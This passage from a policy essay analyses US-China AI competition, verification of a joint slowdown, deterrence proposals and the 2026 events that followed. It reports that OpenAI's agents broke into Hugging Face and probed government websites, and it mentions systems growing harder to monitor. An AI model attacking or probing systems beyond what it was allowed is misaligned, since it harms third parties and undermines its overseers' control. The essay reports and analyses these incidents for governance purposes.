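The gap between the models themselves is much smaller. The best freely downloadable models are Chinese, and by the estimate quoted earlier they are only about four months behind the leaders. If American developers stopped alone, they would therefore lose most of their lead within months.

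However, catching up is easier than pulling ahead. A developer that is behind can use published methods and learn from the leader's models. A developer at the frontier has nobody to copy and needs a great deal of computing power for its own experiments. China would probably struggle to turn a short American pause into a long lead. The argument against a pause is much stronger if the pause lasts several years, because Huawei would have time to make more and better chips.

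### Export controls

Export controls could give the United States a longer lead, and it could use part of that lead to work on safety. Suppose it is 12 months ahead of China and both countries advance at the same speed. If American developers halve their speed, China catches up in 24 months. If a chip shortage also cuts China's speed by a quarter, catching up takes 48 months. With the same shortage, American developers could instead work at three-quarters of their old speed without losing any of their lead.

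The United States still lets Nvidia sell some chips to China under licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the most advanced of these was the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, and that Chinese companies had ordered few (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted the rental of advanced chips in overseas data centres, which Chinese companies had used to get computing power they could not buy.

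Smugglers get around export controls on chips. The CAIS Action Fund estimates that they took 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. The controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry. President Trump made this point on 20 November, saying that if Americans don't sell chips, "they'll make them themselves", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In December the Chinese developer DeepSeek said that one of its models was already serving substantial live traffic on Huawei chips, TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

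A more basic objection is that nothing obliges the leader to use its lead for safety. Bessent wants American companies to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that goal is a reason to keep going fast. Controls may also increase enmity. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader 0.3 ahead chose a safety level of 0.6 when enmity was 0.5. If controls raised the lead to 0.4 but also raised enmity to 1, the leader would choose a lower safety level of 0.4.

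### Agreements on shared dangers

Rivals can also agree to prevent specific events they both fear. Neither government wants terrorists to get a model that can help them make a biological weapon, or a software error to start a nuclear war. An agreement about such events requires less trust than an agreement to slow down, because a government would gain little by breaking it.

The first attempt at AI talks between the United States and China went badly. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to the talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and officials met in Switzerland the following year. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security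 adviser, said Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal for limits as a trap.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep this agreement and still use AI to detect incoming missiles. A false alarm from such a system could reach a president who has only minutes to decide whether to launch.

Talks resumed in May 2026, after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials in the US and China. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between their governments. Bessent said they wanted to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

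During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements, which match closely, though the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". Bessent later said the two sides also expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

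If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company in July instead of Hugging Face, Chinese officials might have taken the attack for an American operation. An incident channel between the two governments could have been valuable then. But OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, and the US government could not have warned China before the company noticed.

The governments also have not explained publicly who will staff the channel or what will happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A channel works only if somebody answers. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

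Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", which would be a much looser limit. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put the understanding in a written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that they haven't said how anyone would monitor it.

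Inspectors could verify compliance with at least part of such an agreement. CSET's *AI Verification* describes inspections limited to the parts of a weapon that control the use of force. If AI can't control those parts, the weapon complies, and inspectors don't need to see the rest. They would have to keep checking, because a later software update could give AI that control.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details. The announcement is at least a change of tone, since he wrote in September that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi, in Shenzhen, called for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks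 and keep AI under human control. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. They could build habits of cooperation, but other disputes can interrupt them. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, which cites Reuters, the two countries' trade negotiators now coordinate most of the AI talks. It helps that trade negotiators meet often, but they also argue about chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the new American rules on rented chips only days before the Shenzhen meeting. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings.

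### The dispute over distillation

About two weeks before Xi's state visit, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The technique is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

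Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an American official said the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Accusations that Chinese companies are stealing from American ones make a larger agreement harder to reach. Americans who believe the accusations will expect China to cheat on a treaty, while Chinese officials may see them as another attempt to hold their country back. Suspected theft also gives American developers a reason to keep their best models private, which makes it harder for others to judge how fast they are moving.

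Yet the American accusation also weakens the argument that slowing down would let China take the lead. If Chinese progress depends heavily on copying American models, it will slow when American companies stop releasing better ones.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of trust. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a system of deterrence with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state saw a rival trying to gain dominance through AI, it would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with a cyberattack and bombing data centres if that failed. States that expected this response would have no reason to try to gain dominance.

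The more a state expects to gain from winning the race, the less the threat of sabotage deters it. If a state values winning at 100 and losing its data centres at minus 50, sabotage has to succeed more than two-thirds of the time before the state should expect a net loss from racing. If winning is worth 1,000, sabotage has to succeed more than 95% of the time. The threat is therefore least effective against a government that believes superintelligence would give it decisive power.

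This kind of deterrence has the advantage of not needing a treaty or international inspectors. *5 Plan A Scenarios*, a LessWrong essay that compares it with more ambitious schemes, notes that people already know how mutual assured destruction works. But a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while an AI project can approach a dangerous level gradually, inside a building that looks the same as before. A government acting on poor intelligence could bomb an ordinary data centre, or wait until the rival had copied its model elsewhere. Either mistake could lead to war between nuclear powers.

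Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree in advance on the order in which they would escalate their responses, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. These precautions would make the threat safer, but they would also require much of the cooperation that the threat was meant to replace.

### A verified joint slowdown

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a detailed plan for a slowdown that the United States and China would both verify. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its co-authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement in 2024. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One co-author told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the final stages of development should take perhaps a decade, "as opposed to just a single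 year".

Buteau, in *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan Not a Forecast*, describes the main parts of the plan:

- Governments track advanced chips and monitor large data centres.
- Developers can keep using existing models, but the agreement limits the training of more dangerous ones.
- Everyone publishes their AI research, so nobody gains much from a secret discovery.
- Governments limit the growth of computing power and robots by auctioning permits, and pay citizens a dividend from the proceeds.
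- If the deal collapses, each side can disable or destroy large data centres before the other can use them to win.

The plan deals with both pitfalls the Tokyo participants named. Companies and countries that are behind can catch up using published research, and the dividend spreads the gains to people who own no part of an AI company.

Maintaining the agreement may be harder than designing it. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that monitoring can detect a violation but doesn't give a state a reason to keep accepting the deal as its leaders and relative power change. The threat to destroy data centres gives each state one reason, but it is too drastic for ordinary disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for providing no procedure to settle disagreements before they escalate that far. Disagreements would be common,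 since experts could easily differ over whether a new training method breaks a limit.

A deal that collapsed could also be worse than no deal. The world would accumulate chips and published ideas during the slowdown, so a race that broke out afterwards would be faster. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that how much this objection matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been without a deal.

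Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2% if the deal holds. Someone who thinks it is 10% without a deal and 40% if the deal collapses should support the deal only if the chance of collapse is below 21%. Someone who thinks it is 90% without a deal and 99% if the deal collapses should support it even if the chance of collapse is 90%. Two people who agree on how fragile the deal is can therefore disagree about whether to sign it.

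Publishing all research is also hard to reverse. A new technique might make already-downloaded models much more dangerous, or let a developer train a powerful model with few chips. The plan's defenders consider this less likely because they think most improvements in method depend on a lot of computing power.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes stricter limits than the AI Futures Project's plan. It would prevent the development of superintelligence until people can develop it safely. States would therefore have less to build on if a race suddenly began. But a state that cheated would have fewer competitors, so a modest secret project could give it a greater advantage than under the AI Futures Project's plan.

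### What inspectors could count

Any joint slowdown needs a way to check that declared data centres do only permitted work and that nobody has hidden others. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that developers house computing power in large facilities, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, and that the amount used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade.

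| Matter to check | Possible method | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips in declared data centres** | Inspectors count them and install cameras | Chips that a state never declared |
| **Location of chips** | Devices on the chips report where they are | Older chips without the devices; tampering |
| **Work the chips do** | Equipment records network traffic, and inspectors re-run samples | Work on hidden chips |
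| **Hidden data centres** | Satellites, electricity use, sales records and interviews | Small sites |
| **Better training methods** | Interviews and access to research staff | Ideas that researchers keep to themselves |

Inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Checking what the chips do is harder. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which taps on a data centre's network record evidence of its work. Inspectors would then choose random samples and examine them on computers with no outside connection, which limits the risk of leaking trade or military secrets.

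Sampling reduces the amount of work inspectors have to check. If 1% of the recorded work breaks the rules, 300 random samples have a 95% chance of including at least one violation. If only 0.1% does, inspectors need about 3,000 samples for the same chance. A large training run would be difficult to hide from that many checks unless it took place somewhere inspectors weren't sampling.

It therefore matters how large a hidden site could be. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, part of a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, measures data centres in H100s, using this Nvidia chip as a common unit. It says that sites with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find ones with about 10,000. Inspectors would need help from the inspected country's authorities to find smaller sites.

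A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could be dangerous. If each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, the site could do 10²⁶ in about ten months. California's law uses that number as its threshold for a frontier model. The largest training runs of 2026 probably use far more, so a project of this size would be well behind. But it would be less far behind if everyone else slowed down or if training became more efficient.

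*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require them to first design special hardware and install it in data centres. A government that waits for a crisis to start this work may be able to verify only the number of chips. In terms of Fudenberg and Koh's model, early work on verification shortens the time a state could cheat unnoticed.

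### Middle powers

Some countries without leading AI developers control technology that those developers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands has not let it sell them to China. Taiwan has most of the capacity to make those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI systems use. Together, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could slow every frontier developer.

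They have used this power mainly to support American export controls, partly because all three depend on the United States for defence. Refusing to supply American developers would put that protection at risk and hurt some of their own largest companies.

Other governments can set safety conditions for access to a large market or to sites for data centres. The EU has gone furthest in setting such conditions, with its AI Act. Sites may be becoming less useful as a bargaining tool, because Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. Middle powers can also pay for safety research and develop inspection equipment, which both rivals might trust more than equipment built by either of them.

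### Experts, summits and the United Nations

Scientists can discuss subjects that their governments are not ready to negotiate. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. During the Cold War, similar meetings, the Pugwash conferences, helped prepare the way for limits on nuclear tests. The scientists could work out which limits were possible, but they needed governments to adopt them.

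International bodies mostly have the power to convene, which means bringing people together and giving them common information. Few have any power to compel:

| Body | Whom it brings together | What it can force states to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Unofficial dialogues** | Scientists and former officials | Nothing |
| **AI summits, since 2023** | Governments and companies | Nothing, because the declarations are voluntary |
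| **UN scientific panel on AI** | 40 independent experts | Nothing, but its reports may influence governments |
| **UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance** | All member states | Nothing |
| **UN Security Council** | 15 states | A great deal, unless a permanent member uses its veto |

The results of AI summits depend heavily on the host and the timing. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the United States and China both signed a declaration that recognised the risk of serious, even catastrophic, harm from frontier AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, which gave more attention to economic benefits, China signed the final statement but the United States and Britain did not. Summits can still prompt companies to act, as in Seoul, where AI companies made their safety commitments.

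The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel and dialogue in August 2025. The panel's job is to summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The UN scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. A shared account of the risks could help if the two rivals disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is. But in Gan's model, labs race harder when each takes account of only part of the danger, which a report would not change.

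The rivalry between the United States and China, which the UN would have to manage, also weakens the UN's influence. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, and the United States voted against appointing the members of the scientific panel. Countries with no frontier developer have a voice in the UN that they lack in talks between Washington and Beijing, but the two governments can ignore it.

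Supporters of an international inspectorate for AI often compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Treaties give the agency's inspectors authority in most countries, but the United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, open only civilian sites that they choose. An AI inspectorate would need much greater access to those two countries.

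## How engaging one kind of actor changes what the others can do

Even a treaty between the United States and China would depend on other actors, including inspectors to verify compliance and developers to follow its terms. An actor can help or hinder others by supplying information, changing their incentives, or granting or refusing them legal permission.

### Information, payoffs and permission

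OpenAI's admission that its agents had attacked Hugging Face gave legislators a real case to cite. Two members of the House of Representatives cited it when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Their bill would ask a federal standards agency to develop ways of finding and controlling AI agents.

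Investors can change how much a slowdown costs AI companies. Martin notes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI shares fell after the heads of the leading companies called for a slower pace. Executives could see from the fall what an actual slowdown might cost them.

Legal permission matters because a company can want an agreement but fear the consequences of making one. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that four paying AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business that month, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Congress could remove much of this risk with an antitrust exemption. Governments can also withdraw permission. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how US export controls forced Anthropic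 to remove public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models in June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month.

One actor's contribution may achieve nothing without another's. In the earlier example, based on Askell and colleagues' work, a company that tested its model got 50 if its rival also tested and 10 if the rival didn't. A company that released at once got 45 if its rival tested and 30 if the rival didn't. If an evaluator's reports make the company 90% sure that its rival will test, it can expect an average of 46 from testing and 43.5 from releasing at once, so it tests.

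Now suppose if both companies wait for tests, each risks an antitrust suit with an expected cost of 5. Testing is then worth only 41.5, so the company releases at once despite the evaluator's work. Congress could reverse this decision with an exemption, which would return the value of testing to 46. A regulator could also reverse it with a fine of 5 for any untested release, which would lower the value of releasing at once to 38.5.

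The table sets out what each kind of actor wants, what it can do and what it needs from the others:

| Actor | Main incentive | Strongest lever | What it needs from others | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Researchers and employees** | Pay, career and conscience | Leaving together | Legal protection; somebody outside who will act on a warning | Each expects a replacement to do the same work |
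| **Campaigns and scientific societies** | A cause or their members' interests | Public pressure | Facts about unreleased models; legislators willing to act | Many supporters but no agreed law |
| **Voters** | Safety and local costs | Elections and local ballots | Candidates who differ on AI | Other issues decide their vote |
| **Independent evaluators** | Reputation and funding | Publishing what they find | Access to companies | Depending on the companies they judge |
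| **Frontier developers** | Revenue and being first | Delaying training or release | Evidence that rivals will do the same; legal permission | Promising restraint only if rivals join in |
| **Investors, suppliers and customers** | Returns, sales or better products | Attaching conditions to money, chips or contracts | Reliable information about risk | Gaining from a developer's speed |
| **Legislatures, regulators and courts** | Votes, economic growth and public safety | Rules that bind every developer | Technical expertise; evidence of danger | Acting late |
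| **Governments acting together** | Security and relative power | A verified agreement | Inspectors; control over their own developers | Agreeing only on what costs them little |

### The sequence from July to November 2026

In 2026 the attack on Hugging Face came before a staff letter, a resignation, a chief executive's call to slow down, a presidential accord and a series of draft laws. The order of these events doesn't show that each caused the next. Good evidence of that would be people giving the earlier event as their reason, or a sign that the later one wasn't already under way.

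The staff letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared a week after OpenAI's admission, and some signatories linked the two. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy and wrote that recent events had shown a need for more alignment resources. But the letter doesn't mention the attack and is mainly about the automation of AI research. According to Axios, Anthropic had already called on 4 June for a coordinated way to pause because of that danger. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* gives some credit to campaigners who had long worked toward such a letter.

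A week is also little time to agree on the wording with OpenAI and collect 1,134 names, so the organisers probably started before the admission. The attack may still have persuaded more people to sign. But the signatories asked only for tools to make pacing possible, which is weaker than the pause Anthropic had spoken of in June. thezvi thinks avoiding the word "pause" won them support.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic six weeks later. In the thread announcing his resignation, he cited the attack as a reason for hope, because it had made pacing agreements between American companies more feasible. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces the thread in Turkish. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he told Axios he finally left because of a combination of competitive pressure and AI systems that were advancing quickly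 while becoming harder to monitor. The attack was therefore at most one of several causes. Coxon had signed the staff letter, but there is no sign that the letter led him to resign.

Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports Coxon's account that he decided alone to resign, then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. They quickly spread his statements, which may explain why so many people read the thread. Some supporters of faster AI development see the resignation as part of a coordinated plot to win regulations that favour the largest companies, but this help doesn't show that anybody planned it. Coxon also didn't weaken the letter's request, because he thought a temporary ban might be necessary.

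Dario Amodei's essay came out four days after the resignation. Amodei named the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons, and wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months". He had also signed the July letter. Coxon is therefore unlikely to have changed Amodei's mind, although the resignation may have affected when the essay came out and how many people paid attention to it. Martin mentions another influence on public opinion, an Anthropic report that users had tried to get Claude's help with research relevant to biological weapons.

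Alberto mentions a more cynical reading, that the essay was marketing for Anthropic's share sale. The fall in AI shares counts somewhat against this, though Amodei might not have expected it. In any case, Amodei asked for less than Coxon did. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that the only thing Anthropic promised to do alone was to let outsiders watch it; any slowing depended on others.

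The clearest causal link in the sequence is between Amodei's essay and Sam Altman's promise to admit evaluators, which Altman made in reply on the same day. OpenAI decided on 25 September to pause training of its most capable models, and announced three days later that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. These decisions are harder to attribute to the essay. OpenAI was also disclosing that month that its agents had broken into or probed American and Australian government websites, and those incidents explain the decisions at least as well as a rival's essay does.

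President Trump responded to the calls for a slowdown by describing the idea that AI will destroy the world as a "hoax". Two weeks later he signed the White House accord with six companies. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* describes the meeting, held five weeks before the midterm elections, as an attempt to address Americans' fears about the technology. Mascellino notes that the companies' promise to stop models from hacking other systems also fits the series of incidents.

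But the White House was already in advanced talks with developers about voluntary safety standards on 1 July, before the attack. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) traces these talks to an executive order in June, so the accord partly continued existing policy. It lacked the limits on speed that Amodei wanted, and AP reports that the companies were already taking, or had previously committed to, some of the steps they promised. Amodei signed it anyway, but said that the way to address AI's risks was "still under discussion".

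The accord can't have led to the main draft law, the FRONTIER Act, because the act came first. Its sponsors introduced the act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, but they had released an early version on 4 June. That version already covered audits, safety plans and models that cause disasters by acting without human oversight, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The attack's influence is clearer in the Stop Rogue AI Act, whose sponsors named the attack as a reason for the bill.

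In October, Anthropic privately sent a draft bill to a few congressional offices. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have needed a court order, which it could have sought only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, including California's SB 53. After Politico obtained a copy, safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Anthropic then said it would revise the section on state laws and reconsider the risk thresholds.

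In his November essay, Amodei asked for much stronger powers. The critics may have influenced him, but by then the Democrats had also won both houses of Congress, which made a strong law more likely to pass. The critics and the Democrats' win may also explain Lori Trahan's plan to add audits of recursive self-improvement to the FRONTIER Act, as may the staff letter, whose signatories had warned of that danger in July.

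Much of the sequence therefore looks like separate responses to the same causes, mainly AI's rapid progress and repeated incidents. If so, the later events might still have happened without an earlier one, such as Coxon's resignation, but with a delay.

### The Montreal Protocol

The order in which scientists, producers and governments acted is easier to trace in the effort to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Many American consumers stopped buying CFC sprays, and the US government banned most of them in 1978. Producers disputed the science and resisted wider limits on CFCs.

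In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The next year DuPont, the largest producer of ozone-depleting CFCs, came out in support of international limits on them. Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported ozone losses beyond Antarctica, DuPont promised to stop making the gases. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

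All three kinds of influence played a part. Scientists supplied the information. The American ban changed payoffs. It limited American producers but not their foreign competitors, which gave the American producers a reason to want the same limits everywhere. The protocol then penalized countries that stayed out by restricting their trade in CFCs with members. It also permitted producers to sell only a shrinking quantity. But the causes are not entirely clear. DuPont hoped to sell substitutes, and it changed its position in 1986, before scientists had established what was destroying the Antarctic ozone.

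The comparison with AI fails in several ways. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, whereas a company like Anthropic depends almost entirely on frontier AI. DuPont could develop substitutes for CFCs, but nobody has a safe substitute for superintelligence. Scientists in any country could measure ozone, while a developer can keep a dangerous model secret. No government expected CFCs to give it military dominance. The treaty also came 13 years after the first warning, and Amodei is worried about the next 6 to 12 months.

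The Montreal Protocol provides some support for modest first steps. Its first limits were too weak to save the ozone layer, but governments tightened them as the evidence and the substitute chemicals improved. However, the limits were binding from the start, unlike the promises in the White House accord, and the treaty required regular scientific reviews.

### Simulation games of an AI race

Researchers also study these interactions through role-play. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Participants spent almost 200 hours acting as the American and Chinese governments and as technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Each team tried to develop AI powerful enough to transform society.

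Several patterns recurred:

- Companies usually raced. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it a low priority internally.
- Companies usually cooperated only after governments intervened, through nationalisation in China or public-private partnerships in the United States. Deception was common even when teams had agreed to slow down.
- Several teams often reached the goal at about the same time, so there was no single winner.
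- Companies sided with their own governments, and the side that was losing often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI.
- Disruptions to the supply of chips slowed progress and increased instability, but didn't stop the race.

Theft of model weights or technical secrets was also among the most common events. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between competitors.

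These results are weaker evidence than the number of games suggests. The designers built the game around conditions resembling a race, so it isn't surprising that players raced. They also wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. The findings are what three facilitators recalled when a specialist interviewed them, without figures for how often each outcome occurred. The players had no money, job or election at stake. American players also struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties, which makes the games a poor guide to how an election would affect AI policy.

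The events of 2026 partly match the games. On the day OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, The New York Times reported that company executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. Their behavior closely resembles that of the players who stressed safety mainly to governments. But in the games, governments usually had to push companies into cooperating, whereas in September several companies asked for cooperation and the US president refused. Role-play is more useful for finding possibilities that planners have overlooked than for estimating how likely they are.

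### Who is responsible and who is vulnerable

The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave their judgments in late 2025 through the Delphi method. In each of three rounds, they rated 24 risks and explained their ratings, which they could revise after reading other experts' reasons.

The experts rated competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads companies or states to release unsafe AI, at 3.49 out of 5 for severity. Only one other risk, dangerous capabilities, scored as high. On average, they estimated a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that a race would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments continued as they were. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so 16.6% is not the estimated chance of mass death.

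With practical precautions in place, the experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell below 10%, while their estimate for extreme concentration of power stayed above 10%. They therefore seemed to think that precautions would do more to reduce the risk of unsafe racing than the risk of a few actors keeping the power and benefits, the other pitfall from the Tokyo workshop.

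They considered general-purpose AI developers and public bodies, including regulators and standards organisations, most responsible for dealing with the risks, and users and the general public most vulnerable to them. The actors best able to reduce the danger would not suffer most of the harm, so they have less incentive to be careful. This is a good reason to give the public some influence, though it doesn't show that the public knows which rules would work.

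The percentages are expert opinions, not measured frequencies, and they predate the incidents of 2026. The study is also not entirely independent of the research on simulation games, because Alexander Saeri co-wrote both.

### The case against involving everybody

Involving more actors takes time. The draft that Trahan and her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, released in June would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it up. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the House Science Committee approved 11 bills carrying most of the package in July, but that none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act, which contained the main safety rules, went to a different committee and had not yet had a hearing. After the election, some incoming committee leaders also lobbied against a single House panel on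 AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues.

Some actors can move before the rest agree. Anthropic had METR's evaluators in place about a month after Amodei's essay, without waiting for Congress. This works well for steps that a company will take alone, but rules meant to bind a company that refuses need a legislature, however slow it is.

Broad coalitions also tend to dilute their aims. As The Decoder points out, the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" did not agree on what it should lead to. A government could meet their vague request by funding a little research. Supporters can reply that a stronger letter would have attracted fewer senior people, and that signing it didn't stop Coxon from asking for much more.

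A third worry is that the best-funded participants will capture the process. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, amuseonx warns that the licensed inspectors in the FRONTIER Act could become a bottleneck. If only three firms qualified and each appointment took nine months, the delay could keep out competitors as effectively as a ban. The bill reduces this danger by requiring licensed inspectors only for the largest developers and ordering a yearly government review of the market for inspectors. A shortage could still affect a newcomer that grew large enough to need an inspector.

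But keeping other actors out wouldn't prevent capture and could make it easier. Anthropic showed its October draft to only a few offices. Outsiders saw the text only because it leaked, and Anthropic promised changes after they objected. Involving them from the start would have been a more reliable check, as long as groups without much money could take part.

Finally, responsibility can become unclear when many actors share it. Under the White House accord, three bodies check a company's precautions, and each may assume another will catch a fault. Government roles also overlap. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over recent incidents. He is also a vice-chairman of the president's new Super Intelligence Force, which is due to assess AI's risks within 120 days. If the assessment misses a danger, it may be hard to say who should have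 found it.

The best answer to this objection is to consult many people but give each decision to one person. For example, employees, evaluators and outside researchers could all report a danger, and a named official would have to decide what to do about it. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach. Licensed organisations would assess the largest developers, but the Secretary of Commerce would decide whether to suspend a model's development over an imminent catastrophic risk.
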